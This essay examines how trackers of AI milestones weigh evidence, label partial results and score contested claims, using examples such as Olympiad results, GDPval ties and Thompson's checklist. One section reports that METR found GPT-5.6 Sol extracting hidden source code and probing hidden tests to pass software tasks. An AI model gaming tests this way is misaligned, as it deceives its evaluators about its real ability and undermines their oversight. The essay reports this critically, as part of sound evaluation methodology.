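Repeating the test will be hard. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu had promised to release dots-note-3.0 openly. In August it released a model from the same series, according to 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026). Outsiders can study that model, but it may differ from the one that was tested. The 2026 problems are also public now, so the next Olympiad would be a better test.

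Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, obtained four more perfect scores by giving the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul reports that agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers. An Anthropic model was therefore grading another Anthropic model, and both might miss the same subtle gap in a proof. Das's test makes it more plausible that several systems could solve the 2026 paper, but a ledger shouldn't list his scores alongside officially graded ones.

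Expert graders can also struggle to give an exact mark when the mathematics is new. In the second round of First Proof, a test of research-level problems organised by mathematicians, the best model got "six or seven" of ten basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. If a milestone required seven, this result would not show whether the model had met it.

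### Correct, new and the machine's own

An Olympiad proof only has to be correct. For a scientific discovery, people also want to know whether it was new and whether the machine made it. Reports often treat evidence of correctness, novelty or machine authorship as evidence of all three.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). But a group in Copenhagen said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

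Laboratory experiments can establish whether the enzymes do what Anthropic described, regardless of who thought of it first, so the Copenhagen account is not a reason to think the finding is wrong.

The group's four years of unpublished work raise a doubt about whether the finding was new, since the result would be new to the scientific literature but not to the people who did the work. The keeper of a ledger has to define "new", and if it means "unknown to anyone", the keeper would need to see the group's dated notebooks, data or drafts.

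Whether the discovery was Claude's depends on what the researchers shared with it and when. If they supplied the main conclusion, Claude may only have restated or extended it. If they supplied measurements and Claude found a pattern they missed, it made a real contribution. If Claude reached the conclusion before receiving any of their findings, their earlier work would affect whether the discovery was new, but not whether Claude made it. The best evidence would be the full, dated conversation logs.

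Anthropic's claim that Claude "helped" could be true even if the Copenhagen group's account is entirely accurate. A milestone that required an AI system to make a discovery on its own would need much stronger evidence than this announcement provides.

Mathematics has similar cases. In 2025 some people got Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary public model, to solve Olympiad problems by adding hints. A commenter on the coordinator's post recalls that the hint for one problem was to use induction, a standard way of proving a statement for every whole number. The resulting proof could be entirely correct, but a person had chosen the method, and that choice can be the hardest part of solving a problem.

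A known result can also have a new proof. Problem 3 in 2026 was about a game in which two players cut up pieces of wood. According to 机器之心, contestants usually turned it into a question about networks, whereas dots-note-3.0 used induction. The setters already knew the answer, but the unusual method is some evidence that the model wasn't copying a standard solution.

### When a failed check should block an entry

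Few results will pass every check, so a keeper who required that would record almost none. A practical rule is to assume the least favourable answer to whatever is still unknown. If the system would then miss the milestone, the entry should wait. Otherwise, the keeper can accept it and state what information is missing.

| Failed check | Block or qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system may have trained on the questions. | Block | It may have recalled the answers. A new set of questions can settle the matter. |
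| Someone gave hints or chose the best answer. | Block any milestone for unaided work | The person may have done the hardest part. |
| The system had more time or better tools than the people. | Block if the milestone requires equal conditions; otherwise qualify | The 2024 Olympiad systems solved the problems, but not under exam conditions. |
| The report doesn't name the harness. | Block if the harness could change the verdict; otherwise qualify | With a pass mark of 90%, Astra passes with one harness and fails with the other. |
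| The developer hasn't disclosed the computing or the number of drafts. | Qualify, unless the milestone limits them | The answers may still be correct and the system's own. |
| The developer arranged the grading but published the answers. | Qualify | Outsiders can mark the answers again, as with OpenAI's proofs in 2025. |
| The developer arranged the grading and kept the answers private. | Block | Nobody else can check them. |
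| Only the developer says that an outside body did the grading. | Qualify if the answers are public; otherwise block | The keeper can attribute the claim to the company while outsiders check the work. |
| Experts find a serious error in the answer. | Block | The system has not done the task. |
| Someone else already had the result. | Block a milestone for new discoveries; ignore for examinations | Examiners know the answers in advance. |
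| People supplied a main finding. | Block "AI discovered"; qualify "AI helped to discover" | The entry should say what the people contributed and what the system added. |

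## Giving a milestone a status, and changing it later

Once the keeper of a ledger decides that the evidence for a result is good enough to record, the milestone needs a status. "Achieved" and "not achieved" are fairly easy to understand. The labels in between cause most of the trouble, because they can cover anything from a near miss to a government announcement.

Trackers describe the status of milestones in different terms. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024) lists fifty signs of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Thompson defines as a machine that performs at the level of a human expert in practically any field. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project from Hamburg, compares events with 53 predictions from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The yearly State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions, which its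 writers grade a year later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine human abilities, such as language and problem solving. Some lists of results in games and other tasks use performance classes.

| System | Statuses | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's checklist | Not achieved, partially achieved, achieved | Whether there has been progress towards the item |
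| *AI 2027 Tracker* | Confirmed, ahead, on track, behind, emerging, not yet testable | The outcome, the pace or the evidence, depending on the label |
| State of AI Report | Hit, partial, miss | The outcome at the deadline |
| OECD indicators | Levels 1 to 5 for each ability | The highest level at which AI performs reliably |
| Performance classes | Optimal, superhuman, high-human, par-human, subhuman | How well a system does compared with people |

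### What each vocabulary can express

Performance classes come closest to the idea of parity, since "par-human" means performing about as well as most people. They suit games, which have an exact record of wins. But "optimal" means that no better performance is possible, which is not a comparison with people. A program that never loses at noughts and crosses is optimal, but it is also at parity, because a careful adult never loses either. "High-human" means better than most people, and since most people don't play Go, a program could earn that label while losing to every club player.

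Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" also grades systems by comparing them with people. A system reaches the superhuman level if it "outperforms 100% of humans" across all tasks. The OECD objects that definitions like this are abstract and hard to measure. The objection is fair, because nobody knows how well the best person could do even at labelling ImageNet photographs.

The OECD describes its own levels in words. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, such as keyword search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. Experts use their judgement where there is no good test. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them.

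These levels can show weaknesses that a yes or no would hide. In the OECD's ratings, completed in November 2024, language models could take in problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. However, two systems at the same level may have little in common. ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO were both at level 2 for social interaction, although ChatGPT was better at solving social problems and AIBO had a body and a basic identity.

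Expert judgement can also be inconsistent. In discussing creativity, the OECD credits recent models with surprising output, which is a level 3 quality, but then states that most generative systems struggle to produce such output. The ratings are now too old to describe current systems, and the OECD planned its first update for the start of 2026.

The *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each prediction only one of six statuses. "Confirmed" describes an outcome; "ahead", "on track" and "behind" describe pace; and "emerging" and "not yet testable" describe the state of the evidence. So if a target is reached a year late, the tracker's keeper has to choose between recording the success and recording the delay.

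This mixture makes the tracker's totals hard to interpret. Its keeper wrote in spring 2026 that most of the scenario's predictions about capabilities were behind schedule. Yet only 4 of the 53 predictions had the status "behind", while 14 were confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. Unless very few of the predictions concern capabilities, some of the late ones must have another status, probably "emerging".

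"Not yet testable" is a useful status because it stops readers from mistaking an untested claim for a failed one. The tracker gives each prediction its own page, with the original claim, the evidence for and against it, the reasons for its status and the evidence that would change that status. AI agents gather new evidence every week, but the tracker's keeper approves every change of status.

The State of AI Report has the clearest definition of a middle status. A prediction is "partial" if it was right about the direction but failed a specific condition. Its examples are the right event at the wrong size, the right trend with the wrong company behind it, and a threshold approached but not crossed. Readers can check whether a grade follows this rule. The definition doesn't cover results that nobody has confirmed, or predictions whose wording is in dispute.

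### What "partially achieved" means on Thompson's checklist

Thompson keeps a dated log of evidence beside his checklist, with green markers for achieved items and orange markers for partially achieved ones. In the log on 14 November 2026, 2 of the 50 items were marked as achieved, 36 were marked as partially achieved, and 12 had no marker.

The orange total is less impressive than it sounds. In a correction of August 2026, Thompson explained that orange denotes documented material progress, including funded programmes, research infrastructure and "enabling work". Eight of the 36 items, including the terraforming of the first planet other than Earth, are orange only because of the Genesis Mission, a programme that the US government launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI.

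Thompson warns that orange means neither complete nor close to complete, but most readers would still take "partially achieved" to mean that some of the thing has been done. Nobody has terraformed any part of a planet, so "work under way" would be a more accurate label. Even that would overstate progress on the item about universal basic income in one region. Its only marker is for a submission that Thompson's own website made to a South Australian inquiry, recommending policies of that kind.

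### Four situations under one label

Leaving aside plans and funding, "partly achieved" can describe four situations:

- **The system has met some conditions but not others.** A milestone might require a material to be new and useful for computing, and the material might only be new.
- **The performance falls short.** Everyone agrees what to measure, and the figure is too low.
- **Nobody has confirmed the evidence.** The system would meet the milestone if the claim were true, but it might not be.
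- **People dispute the wording.** They agree about what happened but not about whether it counts.

More testing can settle an unconfirmed claim, but if the argument is about what a word means, somebody has to make a ruling. If performance falls short, the keeper of the count only has to wait for a better system.

Three items on Thompson's checklist, all orange, show the difference:

| Item | Evidence in the log | Situation | What would settle it |
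|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Novel computing materials | Claude agents designed a magnetic compound for computer memory, which nobody has made. | Evidence unconfirmed | Making the compound and measuring it |
| 22. AI-run company reaches a valuation of $1 billion | Medvi, a telehealth start-up that uses AI for most of its work, was on track for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026. | Wording disputed | A ruling on "AI-run", and a valuation |
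| 33. One million fully autonomous humanoid robots in the workplace | China had registered more than 28,000 humanoid robots by May 2026. | Performance short | More robots at work |

The robot milestone is the easiest to classify. Even if all 28,000 registered robots were fully autonomous and had jobs, they would make up 2.8% of the target. An entry could give that figure, which is more informative than an orange marker and easy to update.

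The Medvi entry is harder to judge. Its founder used AI to write software, produce advertisements, answer customers and analyse the business. People would disagree about whether that makes Medvi an AI-run company or a company run by a man with very good software. The log also includes a sales forecast, although the item requires a valuation, and a note that the New York Times later corrected its article about the company.

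Two other businesses in the log each come closer on one condition. An AI agent called Mona ran a café in Stockholm, where it hired the baristas and negotiated with customers. It has a better claim to be running a business than Lyzr's agent does, but the café's sales in the first two weeks were about $5,700. Lyzr, which sells AI agents, is much nearer to a billion dollars, with a valuation of about $500 million after its own agent had handled much of the fundraising. A keeper should not count the two together as a partial success, because the milestone requires a single company to meet both conditions.

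Item 9 also has more than one kind of evidence. In January 2025 researchers reported making TaCr₂O₆, a material whose structure came from a Microsoft AI model. This evidence is stronger than that for the magnetic compound, since the material exists and matched the predictions. But the material meets only some of item 9's conditions, because the researchers wrote of possible benefits for batteries and fuel cells, not computers.

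A keeper can record all this by separating the verdict from the reasons for it. Each entry would have a verdict of achieved, unmet or contested, followed by notes on the conditions met, the best result so far, the state of the evidence and any dispute about wording. The robots and the magnetic compound would be unmet, so they would be frontier milestones. Only the company might be contested, because people could agree on what it does and still disagree about whether AI runs it. Deciding which of these deserves points is a separate step, but it's hard to do sensibly while all three have the same orange marker.

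### When new evidence arrives

The keeper should write down in advance what evidence would change a status. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades the predictions of an essay that forecast AGI by 2027, does this for every verdict. This makes it harder to dismiss unwelcome evidence or to accept weak evidence for a preferred conclusion.

One entry in Thompson's log is well suited to this approach. In October 2026 Rishit Vora, a software engineer with no training in astronomy, used Claude to search data from NASA's TESS space telescope and found a possible planet about 218 light-years away. Software that is commonly used to check such signals gave it only about a 0.3% probability of being something other than a planet. The find came with published predictions of when the planet should next dim its star, so observations on 19 February and 3 May 2027 can confirm it or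 rule it out. A ledger could mark the evidence as unconfirmed and give those dates for the next review. (Thompson lists the find partly under the colonisation of another planet, which is a stretch.)

Evidence that looked good sometimes turns out to be wrong. In November 2026 Thompson recorded that 48 AI agents had searched laser-scanning images of about 1,200 square kilometres of Mexican jungle overnight and found what seemed to be an unrecorded Maya site, with a plaza, a pyramid at least eight metres tall and three house platforms. Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History replied that it had no knowledge of the site, which it had not yet added to its register. But Estrada-Belli and colleagues had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper, which the agents missed in their literature search.

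Thompson marked the entry as withdrawn on 11 November, explained why, and left the original text in place. This is much better than deleting the entry, because anyone who had read or repeated the claim can find out that it was withdrawn and why. The withdrawn entry still has its orange marker, which is a small fault because a person or program counting markers would include it.

The withdrawal did not change the status of the milestone, item 6, which has more than forty other entries. If the Maya site had been the only evidence, the item should have gone back to "not achieved". The site was weak evidence anyway, because item 6 is "First new discovery (i.e. a new theoretical concept)" and a pyramid is not a theoretical concept.

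Thompson has been less thorough with the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September. His entry describes it as Claude's own discovery and doesn't mention the Copenhagen group's account of its earlier work. That dispute is less clear-cut than the Maya case, so he has no reason to withdraw the entry, but a note about the dispute would help readers decide how much weight to give the claim.

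### When a keeper stops tracking a subject

Thompson's two green items are both in mathematics: the first major new proof and the first major conjecture resolved. He marked them achieved in May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The question is how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with about

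*n*^(1+δ)

such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, and this eventually beats the grid as *n* grows. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ could be 0.014. Other mathematicians checked the proof, and the Fields Medallist Tim Gowers called it a milestone in AI mathematics.

In the same entry, Thompson announced that he would stop tracking mathematics and referred readers to another site. This is reasonable for a milestone that begins with "first", because later proofs don't affect whether it was achieved. Still, somebody has to watch for corrections after the entry is closed, because both green items would need to change if a mathematician found an error in the proof. "Achieved, no longer updated" would therefore be a better label than "achieved" alone.

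Thompson also never explains what makes a conjecture "major". In January 2026 he gave the second item an orange marker when GPT-5.2 solved another of Erdős's problems more or less on its own. The 1946 conjecture is much more famous, so his decision is easy to defend, but readers can't tell what threshold he used, and the date on which AI first resolved a major conjecture depends on it.

Thompson still logs mathematical results that matter to physics or computer science. One example is the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI announced in October. The hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. A change in the number of mathematical entries after May would therefore reflect Thompson's policy more than changes in AI.

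### When the test or the forecast contains an error

An error in a test can change a verdict even if the system's answers stay the same. Suppose a milestone requires a score of 85% on 500 programming tasks, and an audit finds that on 60 of them the marking software rejects correct solutions. A system solved 400 of the 440 sound tasks and failed all 60 faulty ones. People who took the same test solved 410 of the sound tasks and also failed all the faulty ones.

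| | Original test | Sound tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| System | 80.0% | 90.9% |
| People | 82.0% | 93.2% |
| Gap | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Fixed pass mark of 85% | Unmet | Met |
| Within five points of people | Yes | Yes |

The fault reverses the verdict under the fixed pass mark but barely affects the comparison with people, because it lowered both scores. That is a good reason to define parity by comparison, provided people took the same faulty test. If experts had marked the people's solutions by hand and accepted the correct ones, the original gap would have been far too large.

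Removing faulty tasks can also make a test easier, since some of them may have been the hardest. The keeper should publish the scores with and without those tasks and date the change. If too few sound tasks remain, the verdict should be "inconclusive", because a broken test can't show that a system failed. Entries also need to name the version of any repaired test they cite, such as FrontierMath, in which Epoch has corrected errors.

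How a faulty test affects a verdict also depends on what the milestone was about. *AI 2027* predicted that the best system would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best actual score was 74.5%. The prediction was about the score on a named test, so it remains wrong even if the test is a poor measure of programming. But a milestone such as "repairs software as well as a professional" needs new evidence if its only support is a score on a faulty test.

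The prediction was also flawed because "mid-2025" has no exact meaning. In a discussion of *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a co-author of the scenario said he had meant the end of August, but admitted that he had never made this clear and that the middle of the year was also a natural reading. A forecaster who clarifies a deadline after it has begun to matter deserves some suspicion, but this clarification did not affect the result, because 74.5% is well short of 85% on either reading.

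The forecasters had also drawn one of their graphs wrongly, so it showed the length of coding task that AI systems could complete growing faster than they had intended. When they graded themselves, they reported that real progress was slower than the published graph but on pace with the growth they had meant to show. Because the correction makes their forecast look better, it was important that they gave both comparisons. Readers can use the first to judge the forecast as published and the second to judge the reasoning behind it.

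### Corrections, higher standards and rewritten entries

A correction makes an entry match what the milestone always required. Repairing the marking software is a correction, and so is withdrawing the Maya site. Raising the standard is different because it adds a new requirement. If robots had reached a million workplaces and the keeper then decided that a billion would be more impressive, changing the number in the old entry would turn a success into a failure.

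The honest way to raise a standard is to leave the old entry unchanged and add a harder one. Thompson's checklist does this in advance for several items. It has separate milestones for an AI-run company worth $1 billion and one worth $1 trillion, and for a million and a billion humanoid robots in homes. When a system meets the lower standard, nobody has to argue about whether it was too easy, because the harder one is already on the list.

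His wording has also stayed the same. *Alan's ASI checklist (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024), an earlier version of the page last updated in February 2025, has the same fifty items. But someone who maintains a checklist can change it without rewording it, by changing what a status means. The August 2026 correction added nine items to the main status grid as partially achieved, all because of a programme that had begun nine months earlier. Thompson explained that an animation on his site already showed them that way, and he thanked the viewer who noticed the difference. He disclosed and dated the change, but a reader comparing the July and September grids would have seen nine items advance without any new achievement.

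The State of AI Report has a stricter policy of never editing a prediction after publication or quietly revising a verdict. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, and in 2019 it graded the prediction a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, but the report kept the grade and described the later events beside it, because the prediction had covered only one year.

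## Deciding whether a contested milestone earns half a point

Even when a ledger's entries are careful and its statuses are settled, people can reach different totals because they disagree about how many points a contested milestone should earn. For example, a hypothetical ledger of 20 milestones might list 9 as achieved, 6 as contested and 5 as frontier.

| Rule | Points per contested milestone | Total | Share of 20 |
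|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 0 | 9 | 45% |
| Half credit | 0.5 | 12 | 60% |
| Lenient count | 1 | 15 | 75% |

The systems and the evidence are the same in every row. No public tracker of AI milestones appears to have published a rule for giving half credit, though it looks like a natural compromise. The nearest equivalent is in a benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which scores a tie between a model's work and a professional's as 0.5 when measuring how far graders agree. That rule compares two pieces of work and doesn't cover disputes about whether a system has met a milestone.

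### What 0.5 could mean

Suppose a milestone requires an AI system to run a shop at a profit for a year without human help. A person keeping count who scores it 0.5 could mean at least four things.

The number could be a probability. If some of the shop's accounts are missing, the keeper may think there is an even chance that the shop made a profit, and enter 0.5. That number reflects the keeper's uncertainty, since the shop either made a profit or didn't. The entry will change to 1 or 0 when the missing accounts turn up.

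A partial score could also be the share of conditions that the system met. If the shop stayed open all year without help but lost money, the system met two of the three conditions. It would earn 0.67, although the probability that it met the milestone is zero.

Examiners have a well-developed theory for scores of this kind. In 1982 the psychometrician Geoff Masters published the partial credit model, for questions that candidates answer in steps. To work out √(8/0.5 − 7), for example, a pupil has to divide, subtract and then take a square root, and could earn a point for each step. If θ is the candidate's ability and δ_k is the difficulty of step *k*, then

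P(score = *k*) / P(score = *k* − 1) = e^(θ − δ_k).

Each step has its own difficulty, so half marks don't have to represent half the ability. Suppose a task has two steps, with difficulties of −1 and 2. A candidate with an ability of 0 would score nothing 24% of the time, one point 67% and two points 9%. One point is the most likely score for any candidate whose ability lies between −1 and 2.

Cotra's milestone about a mathematics paper would suit this treatment, with one point for the proof and another for the write-up. But examiners estimate the difficulty of each step from many candidates' answers to many questions, whereas a ledger covers few systems, most of which have attempted only some of its tasks. The model also assumes that the markers know which steps a candidate completed, so it can justify credit for a partial success but not for a case where the markers disagree about whether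 the system succeeded at all.

If the keeper has a panel, a score of 0.5 might mean that half the judges think the system met the milestone. That share is easy to confuse with the probability that the system met it. Suppose 7 of 10 judges are convinced, the keeper thought either answer equally likely beforehand, and each judge is independently right 70% of the time. The probability is then about 97%, although only 70% of the judges were convinced. Real judges often read the same reports and make the same mistakes, so the probability would be lower, but it still needn't match the vote.

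An even split may also reflect ordinary inconsistency between judges. Agreement among the professionals who graded GDPval averaged 71%, counting a win against a tie as half agreement. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-grade work on which GPT-5 had lost to a person, about 23% of the new ratings put the model's version ahead.

Finally, 0.5 could represent a degree of truth. Suppose the shop made a profit, but a person signed the lease and sometimes talked the system out of bad purchases. Someone who knew all this could still find the claim that the AI ran the shop without help neither clearly true nor clearly false. Some philosophers hold that sentences with vague terms can be partly true, and on that view the claim might be half true.

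The philosopher Kit Fine described a difficulty for that view in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, "it is pink" and "it is red" might each be half true. But "it is pink and it is red" is plainly false, because the two colours exclude each other, while "it is pink and it is pink" would still be half true. Both statements join two half-truths, so the truth of a combined claim can't be worked out from the degrees of truth of its parts alone.

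Fine proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The strict and lenient counts work in much the same way when the dispute is about wording. A strict count includes a milestone only if the system met it on every reasonable reading, while a lenient count includes it if the system met it on at least one. Timothy Williamson instead argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. If he is right, a score of 0.5 reflects ignorance after all, but no further evidence about the shop would remove that ignorance.

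Whoever keeps the count could interpret half a point in the way that fits each of the four situations behind a partial status, for example as a probability when nobody has confirmed the evidence. But the total would then add probabilities to fractions of conditions met, so it wouldn't measure either one.

### When the total is nearly right and most entries are wrong

Probabilities are the easiest of these numbers to add, because their sum is the number of milestones the keeper should expect to have been met. Suppose the six contested entries in the 20-milestone ledger are those below. The last column is the keeper's estimate of the chance that a careful judge would rule in the system's favour.

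| Contested milestone | Reason for the dispute | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles live television as well as a professional | It was slightly worse on one programme in ten. | 0.9 |
| Teaches a school course as well as a qualified teacher | The pupils did equally well, but an adult kept order in the room. | 0.8 |
| Writes a hit song | A person chose the song from 200 drafts. | 0.3 |
| Runs a shop for a year without help | The owner overruled it several times. | 0.3 |
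| Diagnoses rare diseases as well as specialists | The specialists had no reference books. | 0.2 |
| Makes a scientific discovery unaided | Researchers supplied the main idea. | 0.1 |

The probabilities add up to 2.6, so the expected total is 11.6 out of 20, or 58%. Half credit gives nearly the same result, 60%, even though it scores the subtitles far too low and the scientific discovery far too high.

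If the only choices are 0, 0.5 and 1, the score closest to the probability is 0 when the probability is below 0.25 and 1 when it is above 0.75. Half a point is therefore the closest score for only two of the six entries, the song and the shop. Half credit still gives a total close to the expected one because the errors happen to cancel. If all six claims were as weak as the one about the discovery, the expected total would be 48%, but half credit would still give 60%.

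Keepers have some reason to worry about such an imbalance, because people may confirm strong claims quickly while weak ones stay contested for years. A keeper with a long enough record could check what share of contested milestones judges eventually upheld. If it was 4 out of 20, 0.2 would be a better default than 0.5.

With separate probabilities, outsiders can't easily tell whether a keeper should have written 0.3 or 0.4, so a keeper who wants AI to look impressive could raise all six slightly without attracting much notice. But each probability is a claim about one entry, and anyone can score those claims if the disputes are later settled.

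### Arguments for and against half credit

Under a strict count, a milestone earns nothing if no system has come close to it, and also if half the experts in the field think a system has met it. A strict total could stay at 45% for years while one frontier milestone after another became contested. Half credit would raise the total as that happened, but it would also give different sets of results the same score. A total of 12 out of 20 could come from 12 achieved milestones and 8 frontier ones, or from 4 achieved and 16 contested ones.

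Supporters can also argue that half credit lowers the stakes of each dispute. In a 20-milestone ledger, moving one entry from contested to achieved adds five percentage points to the strict total but only 2.5 to the total with half credit, so people may argue less fiercely about each verdict. But half credit also gives them more to argue about, because the line between unmet and contested now affects the total too. A developer can gain half a point by making a claim arguable, and a critic can take half a point from an achieved milestone by continuing to object.

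The best argument for half credit is that it limits the worst error. With six contested milestones, a strict or lenient total could be off by as many as six (30 percentage points), while a half-credit total can be off by at most three (15 points). These limits hold whatever the probabilities are, so a keeper who knows nothing about the contested entries has a good reason to choose half credit. The argument is less useful to a keeper who has read the evidence and thinks that one claim is strong and another is hopeless.

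One objection to half credit is that it rewards weak claims, since a company can announce a discovery that reasonable people doubt and still earn half as much as it would for a proven success. A defender can reply that a press release nobody can check doesn't meet the definition of a contested milestone, so it should earn nothing. This reply works as long as the keeper enforces the definition. In practice, the keeper will be tempted to label any awkward case "contested", because that offends neither the company nor its critics.

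Half credit also hides why a milestone is in doubt. The song and the shop both get 0.5, but a keeper could settle the song with a rule about choosing between drafts, while the shop needs a ruling on how much interference counts as help. The keeper can print the reasons beside the scores, but people who see only the total will still miss them.

Publishing the strict and lenient totals together deals with most of these objections. For the example ledger, the headline would be "9 to 15 of 20, with six contested". Readers can work out the half-credit score from that range because it is always the midpoint, but they can't recover the range from a score of 60% alone.

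The range is wide, and readers might assume its ends are as likely as its middle. If the six disputes are independent and the probabilities in the table are right, the strict total has about a 0.7% chance of being correct, the lenient total has about a 0.1% chance, and the true total has an 87% chance of lying between 11 and 13. A keeper willing to publish probabilities should therefore give the expected total as well as the range.

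### Ties on GDPval

A half point is easier to justify when it represents a tie. In chess, each player gets half a point for a draw, and nobody disputes the result. GDPval's graders could also call a tie when they compared models' work with experts' on 220 of its tasks.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 paper, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure counts a tie as a full point, so counting it as half a point would lower the score. Patwardhan and colleagues described the result as "just over half" of the tasks in one version of the paper and, correctly, as "just under half" in another. The error matters because 50% is the obvious pass mark.

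In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gave enough detail for readers to apply their own rule for counting ties. It lists clear wins, wins or ties, and a score labelled "no ties". The rows for ties, losses, and wins plus half the ties are calculated from those figures.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
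| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Wins plus half the ties | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-5.2 Thinking narrowly fails if only clear wins count and passes comfortably under the other rules. The rule also affects how fast the models seem to have improved. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the score rose by 14 points if only clear wins count, 23 points if ties count as half and 32 points if ties count as wins. More than half of the 32-point rise came from additional ties.

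If a tie earns half a point, a model scores at least 50% exactly when it wins at least as often as it loses. Counting ties as full points lets a side reach 50% even if it loses more often than it wins, because both sides get the point. By that rule, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.9% against the experts and the experts scored 50.2% against GPT-5.2 Thinking, so both would pass.

The "no ties" scores are some evidence that half a point is also about the right amount. They probably come from making graders choose a winner, since leaving out the ties would give GPT-5.2 Thinking a different score, 63.1%. On that assumption, the model would have won about 53% of the comparisons graders had called ties, compared with about 54% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 48% for GPT-5. Scoring a tie as half a point therefore closely predicts the forced choices.

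Ties should arguably still earn a full point, because parity means doing as well as people and a tie is a judgement that the model did so. If a milestone is worded as "at least as good as the expert's work in most tasks", a tie should count the same as a win. If it is worded as "experts' work no longer wins more often", a tie should earn half a point. The keeper has to decide which of these the milestone means before seeing the results.

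In 2026 OpenAI's headline figures counted ties along with wins. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model matched or exceeded professionals in 83.0% of comparisons. *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 Thinking did, half credit for ties would reduce its score to about 74%. In the very unlikely case that the 84.9% consisted entirely of ties, its score would fall to about 42%.

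Epoch AI's GDPval page shows the win rate by default and lets readers switch to wins plus ties. Two people could therefore record different scores for the same model if one copies the figure from Epoch's chart and the other copies OpenAI's headline.

GDPval's ties don't justify giving contested milestones half a point. A grader records a tie after examining both pieces of work. When a milestone is contested, people haven't agreed on a result, and there may be no reason to think the two sides are equally likely to be right.

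### How METR counts cheating

A success can also be contested because the model broke the rules of the test. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put code into intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

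| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a milestone requires a time horizon of 40 hours. The estimate falls short if cheating counts as failure but exceeds 40 hours under the other two scoring rules. The midpoint of 11.3 and 270 hours, about 141, would be a poor compromise because none of the three rules produces that estimate.

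Giving each cheated attempt half a point would be worse. The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. If a model cheated on every long task and earned 0.5 each time, its success rate would never fall below 50%, so its time horizon would have no limit, even if it couldn't honestly complete any of those tasks. Half credit would also make cheating the better strategy on any task where an honest attempt had less than a 50% chance of success.

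METR's standard rule has a drawback too. The 11.3-hour estimate may be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. But if a milestone requires a model to complete tasks within the rules, a cheated attempt doesn't show that the model has met it.

Leaving out the cheated attempts isn't neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A ledger should give all three, as METR does, and mark the 40-hour milestone "inconclusive".

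### A bet that needs eight out of ten

Half credit can do harm when something depends on the total reaching a threshold. The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, for example, depends on whether AI meets at least eight of ten milestones. Suppose AI has clearly met seven and clearly not met one. The other two are contested, and each is as likely as not to have been met.

The bet should pay out only if AI met at least one of the two contested milestones, and whether it did depends on how the two are related. Half credit brings the total to 7 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 8, so the bet pays out, even though each milestone is either met or not.

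| The two contested milestones | Half-credit total | Chance that AI met at least 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 50% chance | 8 | 75% |
| Both met or both unmet, with a 50% chance of each | 8 | 50% |
| Exactly one met | 8 | 100% |
| Independent, each with a 20% chance | 8 | 36% |

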